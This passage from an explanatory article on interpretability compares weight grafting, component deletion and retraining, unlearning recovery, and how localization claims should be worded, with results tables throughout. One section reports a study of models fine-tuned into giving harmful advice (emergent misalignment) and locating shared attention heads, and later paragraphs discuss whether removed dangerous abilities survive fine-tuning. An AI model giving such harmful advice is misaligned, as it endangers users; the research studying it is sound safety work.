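where *γ* is 1 for the weights they copied and 0 for all the others. To choose *γ*, they started from the weights that had moved most and adjusted the selection to reduce the error on the task. They didn't retrain any weights after grafting.

With up to 4,096 training examples per class, grafts that copied at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task. On one sentiment task, the graft scored 92.4% and the fully fine-tuned model 92.3%. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%. Guessing would get about half of the QNLI questions right, so the graft kept about 91% of the fine-tuned model's advantage over guessing. Grafting randomly chosen weights, or the weights that changed most during fine-tuning,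 worked much worse. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) compared this method with a different way of choosing the weights and found similar accuracy on language tasks.

The same study contains a counterexample to the inference from training. A method called BitFit trains only a network's biases, the constants added to its units' inputs, and it performed about as well as full fine-tuning on these tasks. But when Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model and grafted only the biases, the resulting model lacked the skill. Biases can learn the skill when only they are trained, but it doesn't end up in them during ordinary fine-tuning.

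The two-weight network shows the same distinction. If gradient descent trains both weights together, each goes from 1 to √2, or about 1.41. Grafting either one onto the original network gives 1.41*x*, which is 41% of the change. The two grafts together account for 83%, and the remaining 17% comes from the interaction between the weights. If we train only *w*₂, grafting *w*₂ gives the whole change and grafting *w*₁ gives none of it. Both trained networks output 2*x*, so a graft can show where one training run made its change, but it can't show that the doubling has to happen there.

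The training method matters in real models too. The small grafts worked when Panigrahi and colleagues trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. When they trained on a single task with AdamW, a more common method, they found no small region that worked well unless they also penalized the total movement of the weights. Grafting, like denoising, can show that a region is sufficient but can't rule out that another region would work as well.

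Still, the regions seem specific to particular skills. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained one model on eight tasks at once, the regions for different tasks hardly overlapped. Grafting one region helped with its own task and a few similar ones, but not with the others.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ran the opposite test, removing part of a learned change from the fine-tuned model. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful advice, with adapters on both attention and MLP matrices. In each copy, they replaced the outputs of five selected attention heads with those heads' outputs from the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

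| Harmful advice about | Fine-tuned model | Five selected heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three copies, which is better evidence of a shared location than the success of any single adapter. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. Because it restored the heads' outputs rather than their weights, it also undid any changes that had reached those heads from adapters in earlier layers.

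All these methods locate a difference between two models, and the original model supplies everything else the skill needs. Panigrahi and colleagues tested this by setting the weights outside the region to zero instead of their original values. Without retraining, even regions containing 90% of the weights then failed at the task. The few thousand grafted weights were enough to adapt RoBERTa's knowledge of language to a new task, but that knowledge remained in the other weights.

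## What changes when the remaining weights can retrain?

Fine-tuning a single component lets its weights change while the rest stay frozen. The opposite experiment removes the component and lets the rest change. It answers a different question from deletion, although researchers often call both of them ablation. Deletion measures how much a trained network relies on a part, and training without the part measures how much the task needs it:

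reliance = accuracy of the full network − accuracy of the same network after deletion

need = accuracy of the full network − accuracy of a network trained without the part.

If training worked perfectly, need could never exceed reliance, because the reduced network could learn exactly the weights that deletion leaves behind. Need can be much smaller, because the reduced network can also learn different weights. Self-repair affects only reliance, since it happens within a single run while the weights stay fixed.

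### Deleting blocks from a sequence labeler

The clearest comparison comes from Tian, who trained convolutional networks to label each of 4,096 positions in a genetic sequence by which of two populations it came from. A convolutional layer computes its output at each position from a small window of nearby positions. These networks had nine blocks of such layers, and the stretch of sequence that could affect each output grew from 9 positions after the first block to 2,049 after the last. Tian deleted the last eight blocks from the trained network, and separately trained a new network with only the first block.

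| Data | Accuracy lost by deletion | Accuracy lost by training without the blocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated genomes | 0.3511 | 0.0423 | 8.3 |
| Real human genomes | 0.2919 | 0.0181 | 16.1 |

The first row averages five levels of difficulty. At the middle level, the full network was right 96.1% of the time and the network trained with one block was right 91.6% of the time. After deletion, the full network was right only about 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. The ratio for real genomes is less certain, because it comes from three training runs and its denominator was small and varied a lot between runs.

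The gap comes from the normalization layers inside the blocks. Each one standardizes its input *x*_t at position *t* by computing

*z*_t = *γ*(*x*_t − *μ*)/*σ* + *β*,

where *γ* and *β* are learned constants. In these networks, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation over the whole sequence, so every position receives a summary of all the others, however narrow the convolutional window is. The labels come in long runs, and many sequences have a single label from end to end, so this summary is very informative. A network trained with one block learns to get the summary from the normalization layers it has. The full network still has those layers after deletion, but its weights are adapted to receiving the summary through the missing blocks.

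Testing one position at a time would miss this route. Adding the same constant to every *x* leaves *z*_t unchanged, so the influences of all positions on *z*_t must sum to zero. The other positions together therefore influence *z*_t as much as position *t* does, with the opposite sign. But each normalization layer pools about 33,000 values, so any one of the others has a negligible effect.

As a control, Tian changed how the networks computed the normalization statistics and kept the task, architecture and random seeds the same.

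| Normalization statistics | Lost by deletion | Lost by training without the blocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4249 | 0.3740 | 1.1 |
| Computed at each position separately | 0.4371 | 0.3741 | 1.2 |
| Pooled during training, fixed constants afterward | 0.4662 | 0.3687 | 1.3 |
| Pooled over the sequence | 0.4165 | 0.0424 | 9.8 |
| Pooled over the sequence and groups of channels | 0.4099 | 0.0452 | 9.1 |

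Ordinary compensation can't explain the large ratios. Surviving blocks can compensate and retrained weights can adapt in every row, yet the ratio is only 1.1 to 1.3 when no summary of the sequence is available. Compensation within a run would also make deletion look less harmful, which would narrow the gap.

Tian concludes that deletion overstates what the blocks contribute, because it also cuts the route through their normalization layers. The control only partly supports this. Deletion did about the same damage in all five rows, but the rows differed in how well a network could learn to do without the blocks. This is strong evidence that pooled normalization can replace the blocks, and weaker evidence about how much of the damage in the trained network came from cutting that route.

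Whether the network is retrained can also change a conclusion about task difficulty. When Tian removed only the last six blocks, the share of above-chance accuracy that survived deletion fell from 0.79 on the easiest genomes to 0.28 on the hardest. With retraining, it fell only from 0.97 to 0.90. From the deletion results alone, a reader might conclude that harder tasks need long-range blocks much more than easier ones do.

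This particular cause does not apply to most language models, since transformers usually normalize each position separately. Tian also checked the code of 13 published sequence labelers and found that two used pooled statistics of this kind.

### Pruned networks

Engineers prune a network by permanently removing parts to make it smaller, then usually fine-tune what remains. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested whether the surviving weights were worth keeping by replacing them with random ones and training the pruned architectures from scratch. An image classifier that scored 93.63% before pruning scored 93.41% after pruning and fine-tuning, and 93.78% when trained from scratch with as much computation as the original. The results were similar for most methods that remove whole channels (sets of units that share a filter). Reaching that accuracy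 therefore did not require the weights that the pruning methods had selected as important. When Liu and colleagues pruned individual weights instead, training from scratch fell short of fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large image dataset.

*Dynamical Isometry* (2021), by contrast, found that after whole filters were removed, fine-tuning the remaining weights with a better learning-rate schedule beat training from scratch. An estimate of what a network needs therefore depends on how well researchers train each network they compare.

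In language models, the damage from deletion and the recovery after retraining both depend on the task. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting one layer of the model OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a math dataset but by about 1% on a coding dataset. Deleting a different layer lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

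*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) found that retraining restored classification much better than step-by-step reasoning. The pruned Llama model recovered about 90% of its original accuracy on classification benchmarks. On school math problems, pruning had reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 0.9%, and retraining on such problems raised it only to 51.5%. This doesn't prove the task needs the missing layers, because the researchers deliberately used modest amounts of data and computing power. They also tested a model that other developers had cut to half its layers and then retrained on about 94 billion tokens, and it still had large deficits in math.

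### Relearning a removed concept

Accuracy can recover without the original mechanism coming back. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied where a removed concept reappears. They fine-tuned small language models to find the names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to location names, removed the top half and retrained the models. The table shows F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, before and after retraining for two or eight epochs (passes through the training data).

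| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | 2 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, location neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Before retraining, the neurons in DistilBERT that responded most to locations were concentrated in layer 6, the last layer. After retraining, the largest share was in layer 4. In GPT-2, they became more evenly spread across layers. The neurons that came to represent locations had often responded to related words before. One that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" later also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese".

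The recovery in DistilBERT is clear, but the evidence that the concept moved is weaker. Lo and colleagues defined a neuron's responsiveness by its rank within the model, so some surviving neurons had to rank highest regardless of what they had learned. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing the location neurons, which suggests that the highest-ranked neurons were not the ones that mattered most in that model. The retraining data also included labeled location names, so the models could have relearned the concept even if the removal had erased it completely.

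Retraining can also restore a damaged mechanism in its original components if they are still there. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* fine-tuned GPT-2 small for five epochs on IOI sentences that incorrectly ended with the subject's name. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06, and name mover 9.9 began promoting the subject instead of the indirect object. After further fine-tuning on correct sentences, the original circuit re-formed, and head 9.9 promoted the indirect object more strongly than it had before the damage.

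### Recovery after unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. The ideal comparison is therefore a model retrained without those data, but retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, so researchers often just check whether the unlearned model can still produce the unwanted answers.

That check can miss information that remains in the weights. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that brief further training often restored what language models seemed to have forgotten, and that lasting removal without wider damage was rare. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with ones retrained without the data. Even when the outputs suggested successful forgetting, the unlearned classifiers' internal representations differed from those of the retrained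 networks more than independently retrained networks' representations differed from one another. The unlearned classifiers also relearned the missing class faster than the retrained ones learned it. Faster relearning is better evidence that information survived than relearning alone, since any network with spare capacity may be able to learn the class again.

The result of retraining also depends on where training starts. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and found that most suppressed the information without removing it. Retraining from a pretrained model also left the information recoverable, because the pretrained features already captured much of it. An experiment that trains a network without some part or data therefore has to specify what the network contained at the start.

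### Training without a mechanism

Researchers can also test whether a network needs a mechanism by training it in a way that rewards the mechanism less. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Their sudden appearance during training coincides with a sharp fall in loss. Some researchers suggested that they enable a wide range of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

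Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this with two 1-billion-parameter models. They trained one normally and the other without the loss on tokens it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair, which made up 31.7% of the training tokens. The second model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower. In a shorter run, ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens hardly affected copying, so the drop did not come simply from computing the loss on fewer tokens.

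The model with weaker induction heads could still learn tasks whose answers it could not copy, such as giving the capital of a country after seeing other country-capital pairs. It averaged 19.5% on 34 such tasks, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the right answer never appeared among the examples in the prompt, it scored 22.1% and the normal model scored 15.1%. This kind of learning can therefore develop without strong copying. But some induction heads remained, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with none. It also doesn't show that the normal model makes no use of its induction heads on these tasks.

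### Can a retrained network correct a claim about the original?

A retrained network is a different network, so its behavior can't by itself refute a claim about how the original works. Suppose two inputs carry the same information and a trained network uses only the first. Deleting the first input ruins this network's performance because the network relies on it, even though a network retrained without that input learns to use the second.

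The problem also arises in real models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, 2025) reports that all the normalization layers can be removed from GPT-2 models if the remaining weights are fine-tuned. For GPT-2 XL, this raised the loss by only 0.03. But the two versions work somewhat differently. The original models contain "confidence neurons", which adjust how certain the predictions are, and these neurons are inactive in the models without normalization.

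*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposes a test called remove-and-retrain for methods that rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a classifier. The test removes the top-ranked pixels and retrains the classifier on the altered images before measuring the drop in accuracy. Without retraining, accuracy can drop simply because the altered images look unlike anything in the training data. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the images rather than from missing information.

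Hooker and colleagues remove the top-ranked pixels from the training and test images and train new classifiers. They argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original classifier. If accuracy does not drop, the pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may carry the same information. They suggest removing more pixels until every copy of the information is gone and accuracy falls sharply. In this test, many popular ranking methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

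Retraining can reveal redundancy in the images, but it doesn't show which copy of the information the original classifier used. Even a drop in accuracy after retraining is only indirect evidence about the original, which may have ignored information that the retrained network would use. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found another problem, a persistent bias in favor of blurry rankings.

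Retraining can still correct the mistake of inferring that a task requires a component because one trained network relies on it. Tian's small networks show that a network can label these genomes well without the long-range blocks, but the full network may still have depended on them. To learn what the blocks did there, a researcher would have to intervene in the full network, for example by deleting the blocks' convolutions while supplying the original normalization statistics to later layers.

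### Choosing between deletion and retraining

Deleting a part of a trained model is useful for studying that model with its weights fixed, including which parts it uses to produce its answers. For a designer planning the next model, it is more useful to train a network without the part, provided that the networks with and without it both get enough training to perform well.

An engineer who plans to prune an existing model and fine-tune it needs a comparison that starts from the existing weights and uses the data and computing power available. Results from training the pruned model from random weights could overestimate or underestimate how well it would perform after fine-tuning, as the disagreement over pruned image classifiers suggests.

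If a developer removes a dangerous ability from a model, keeps the weights private, and does not train the model further, the main question is whether users can still elicit the ability. If others can download and fine-tune the model, or the developer plans further training, the removal also has to survive retraining.

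## Can a behavior be said to live in one component?

Researchers often say that a behavior lives in one head, neuron or layer. The phrase can mean at least six things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The intact model relies on the component | Ablate or noise it while the rest runs normally |
| The component is enough when the rest is corrupted | Restore its clean value in a corrupted run |
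| Nothing else can take over | Remove it together with possible backups, and retrain without it |
| Its state carries the specific content | Move its activation to a prompt that calls for something else, and check whether the output follows |
| Its role persists across prompts | Keep the same component and repeat the tests on new wordings and tasks |
| Its role survives retraining | Repeat the tests after fine-tuning, or in a separately trained network |

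A component can pass one test of whether a behavior lives in it and fail another. In the IOI task with unrelated names, the intact model relies heavily on S-inhibition head 8.6, but restoring that head in a corrupted run does almost nothing. Name mover 9.9 shows roughly the opposite pattern. Saying that the behavior "lives in" a head would not distinguish these two cases.

### The neurons behind a True/False verdict

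Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons in each of four chat models that are among the best candidates for a localized behavior. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the core is neuron 11,065 in layer 18, one of more than 450,000 in the model. Its output raises the logits of "true" and "yes" and lowers that of "false".

The researchers kept only the pairs of matching true and false statements that a model judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the preference for the right verdict as the average logit of the right words minus that of the wrong words, summed over the two statements in each pair. Then they replaced the core neurons' values with those from the partner statement.

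| Model | Core neurons | Preference, intact | Preference, core swapped | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

This is strong evidence that the intact models rely on these neurons. But the percentages are easy to misread, because the swap reverses the neurons' signal instead of just removing it. If the core carried the whole difference between the two statements, the swap would make the model treat each statement as its partner, and Llama's preference would go from 7.78 to −7.78, a drop of 200%. If the preference changes in proportion to the core's signal, just removing the signal would lower the preference by half as much as the swap does, or 26% to 28%, and the rest of the model would supply the other 72% to 74%.

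The same experiment also counts against the claim that the core is enough. Putting the core's values from a true statement into a run on a false one is a denoising patch if we call the true statement the clean one. Averaged over both directions, the right verdict still scored higher than the wrong one, so the rest of the network had more influence than the core even when the core's values favored the wrong verdict.

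The result gives some support to the claim about content, since the verdict shifted toward the partner statement. It provides little evidence about other prompts, because Ahmad and colleagues used one template and read the answer at one position. The later units that respond to the core in the chat models respond similarly in the base models, before instruction tuning, which provides some evidence about retraining.

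### Moving a head's state to another prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested the claim about content more severely. The study used three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of short question: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. It put attention heads through four tests:

1. Set a head's output to zero at every position, and look for heads whose removal harms one kind of question more than any other.
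2. Train a simple classifier to read the kind of question, or the requested operation, from the selected heads' outputs.
3. Ablate the heads, then restore their clean outputs in the same prompt and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
4. Move the heads' activations from a prompt that asks for one operation to a matched prompt that asks for another.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the ability to answer questions about clock times seemed to be localized in a few heads. Ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of question. Restoring the top-ranked head's output at the prompt's tokens recovered 82% of the loss. Quirke then moved that head's state from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But a control patch between prompts with the same operation raised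 the corresponding score by 1.338, so the head's state had carried general features of the prompt, not the instruction to add.

Eight of the heads or groups of heads that Quirke reports in detail passed the first three tests, but none of them passed the fourth. In four cases the patch changed the score by 0.02 or less, in one it lowered the score by 0.21, and in three the controls changed the score about as much as the patch did.

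A failed transfer is informative only if the test can detect a successful one, so Quirke tried a function vector, an average activation that represents a task shown by examples. Adding one to Qwen raised its success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open. The same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite, and the test of the heads required something closer to such an override. Among three small transformers trained to add and subtract, one had a state that Quirke could use to override the instruction. Using that state raised success from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best control.

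So the negative result doesn't prove that the chat models have no movable state for an operation. The full set of transfer controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and Quirke didn't test MLPs this way. A head could also hold part of an instruction that works only when other components hold the matching part, like one input of an AND structure. Moving that part alone would then fail, even though the head contributes to the operation.

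### Choosing heads by ablation or by patching

Ablation and patching can also lead to different heads when researchers search for the best set. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, some B and some C, and measured its preference between two answer words, such as "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. They wanted to find the heads that make this preference change when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

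They scored each set of heads in two ways. The removal score is the share of this change that disappears when they set the heads' outputs at the final position to zero. The recovery score measures how closely they can reproduce the change by setting the heads' outputs to their averages over prompts with the other count. A perfect score is 1 on both, and overshooting lowers the recovery score.

| Heads chosen for | Average number of heads | Removal score | Recovery score |
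|---|---|---|---|
| Removal only | 5.00 | 0.890 | 0.645 |
| Both equally | 5.75 | 0.836 | 0.868 |
| Recovery only | 6.25 | 0.725 | 0.895 |

The best heads for one purpose are therefore not the best for the other, although a compromise does fairly well at both. This disagreement is milder than the one over single IOI heads, partly because the search evaluates heads together and can include several that depend on one another.

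The order of the symbols mattered more. When all the Bs came first, one head gave a removal score of 0.906. When all the Cs came first, Li and colleagues needed 12 heads, their maximum, and reached only 0.655. The 12-head set worked well on prompts with the Bs first (a recovery score of 0.958), but the single head did poorly on prompts with the Cs first (0.129). The difference in set size can't explain all such failures, because even with eight heads in every set, recovery scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89 on orderings not used to select the heads. A negative score means that patching left a larger mismatch than doing nothing.

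Some of the heads did matter outside these artificial prompts. Li and colleagues gave the model reports such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed" and asked which of two states more reports supported. Ablating eight heads chosen only on symbol prompts with yes/no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, from 77.2%. Ablating random sets from the same layers reduced it by 0.8 points, and ablating heads chosen on the reports reduced it by 15.2. The shared heads may help weigh evidence, or may only help write "yes" and "no".

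### Heads that work against the answer

A group of heads can seem irrelevant because its members have opposite effects. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied heads that respond to the examples in a prompt. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers labeled A or B under a hidden rule, such as A if the sum exceeds 7, followed by a fifth pair for the model to label. The experiments used two families of rules on three Pythia models, for six settings in total.

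Wang changed the rule behind the examples and measured how much of the resulting change in the answer passed directly through each head. *Writers* are heads that moved the output toward the right label by at least 5% of the total change, and *cancellers* are heads that moved it away by at least as much. Across the six settings, heads qualified as writers 54 times and as cancellers 27 times. Wang then ablated the groups on 500 new prompts per setting.

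In the smallest model, on rules like the one above, removing the writers lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25. Removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both changed it by 0.00. A researcher who removed only the two groups together would have missed both effects. Removing the cancellers also improved accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 points.

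However, these models were poor at the task, with accuracies of only 55% to 61% on a choice between two labels. Accuracy also depended on the replacement value. For Pythia-1B on rules about remainders, replacing the writers' outputs with zero cut accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%, but replacing them with their averages raised it to 63.4%. The average log-probability difference fell in both cases, so we can be more confident about the direction of that effect than about the effect on accuracy.

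Labels such as "canceller" don't describe what a head does in every task. In Pythia-410M, one group of cancellers opposed the right answer in one task but supported it when the task was to give antonyms, where ablating the group lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56.

### Other prompts and other training runs

Other studies find that a component can stay important while its role changes. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found several families of circuits for IOI prompts instead of one universal circuit. Some heads did the same work in different sentence templates. Others appeared in both circuits but used quite different signals in each.

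A component may also recur across a task's prompts because it is useful for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studied five models on six tasks, selecting the 10% of heads and MLPs with the highest attribution scores on each of 1,000 prompts per task. A task's circuit was the set of components selected on at least half of its prompts. These circuits were consistent, covering a median of 88.6% of the components selected on a single prompt. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a different attribution method. Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but covered a median of only 3.9% of the neurons selected on a single prompt.

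A component's role can also change during training. Barez and colleagues describe cases where an algorithm persists while the components that carry it out change, and others where induction heads become function-vector heads. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that the residual stream was more similar across separately trained copies of small transformers than individual heads were. A head identified in one checkpoint may therefore have no exact counterpart in the next.

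### The case for conditional localization

A conditional effect is still a fact about the model. A deployed model's weights don't change between answers, so if ablating a head lowers a logit by 1.2 on some prompt, repeating the test will give the same result.

Ordinary causal claims also depend on background conditions. We say that striking a match lit it, even though it wouldn't have lit without oxygen. It would be almost impossible to find a behavior that lives in one component regardless of what the rest of the network does, since even an attention head that writes the answer needs the embeddings before it and the unembedding after it. A still stricter standard would require that no other component could ever learn to produce the behavior, and hardly any behavior of a trainable network would meet it.

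The condition also matters less when components interact weakly, and a single number can then describe a component's effect well enough. In all six of Wang's settings, the effect of removing writers and cancellers together differed from the sum of the separate effects by at most 0.09. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, noising and denoising rank the heads almost identically.

Many uses need only the conditional effect. For example, developers steering a model toward or away from refusals can search for the layer where adding a vector works best. The vector only has to work in that model on the requests it receives, even if other layers could also produce refusals. Barez and colleagues describe localization as a standard first step in steering, probing and knowledge editing, though not a complete analysis of a mechanism.

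Monitoring a behavior may not require locating it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studied a model's tendency to defer to cues from an authority. A monitor could detect this behavior even from the final answer alone, although seven kinds of patching test found no compact site for it.

### When the rest of the network matters

The conditional effect is a poor guide to removing an ability. Deleting the three name movers in GPT-2 small, for example, would leave most of its ability to name the indirect object. To remove that ability, a developer has to know what the other heads do after the deletion.

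Showing that a model lacks an ability is even harder. One prompt or intervention that brings out the ability can show that the model has it, but showing its absence requires ruling it out in every state of the network that a user could bring about. If users can fine-tune the model, this includes showing that the remaining weights can't relearn the ability.

*Weight Patching* (2026) points out that a component's activation can be important for an ability even if its own weights don't implement that ability, since the component may be passing on what earlier components computed. This also makes it harder to predict how a fine-tuned model will behave, because freezing or editing the component's weights might leave the source of the ability unchanged. The weak relation between causal tracing results and the success of fact editing suggests that causal tracing has a similar limit.

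Freezing a deployed model's weights does not hold the rest of the network in one state, because every new prompt changes the activations, as Wang's cancellers show. The defense is therefore strongest for prompts like the tested ones. Developers can check a monitor or steering vector against the requests a model receives and correct it when its performance falls. They can't check a claim of absence this way, because the prompt that would refute it may be one nobody has tried.

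### How to word a localization claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating exactly which quantity an experiment estimates, which interventions it covers, and which explanations the evidence cannot distinguish. In its example, a probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. That result does not justify calling the layer *the* refusal mechanism or expecting the same effect on new kinds of attack.

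A claim about a single component should specify the model and checkpoint, the prompts, the state of the rest of the network, the replacement value, the output measure, the size of the effect and the result of a matched control. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) shows why the output measure belongs in the claim. A pathway from a cue to an answer looked concentrated when scored at one answer position, with a ratio of 2.85 over the control. When the score covered the whole sequence, the ratio fell to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104% of the full effect.

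| Short claim | Wording that shows the conditions |
|---|---|
| The True/False verdict lives in one neuron of Llama | In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on statement pairs it judges correctly in one prompt template, giving neuron 11,065 of layer 18 its value from the opposite statement lowers the preference for the right verdict by 52.7%. Later components are free to respond. |
| The name movers produce the indirect object | In GPT-2 small on IOI prompts, zeroing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28 with the eight backup heads in place and by 1.00 after their removal. |
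| Qwen's time heads select addition | In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zeroing five heads lowers the log-probability of right answers to clock-time questions by 1.875. Moving the top head's state from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt has no more effect than a control patch. |

A title or summary may have no room for all of this, but it can still use a more exact verb. "Relies on" is accurate after an ablation in the intact model, while "can restore" is better after a denoising patch. "Carries" requires a successful transfer between prompts, and "is the only source of" requires tests in which the rest of the network could take over.
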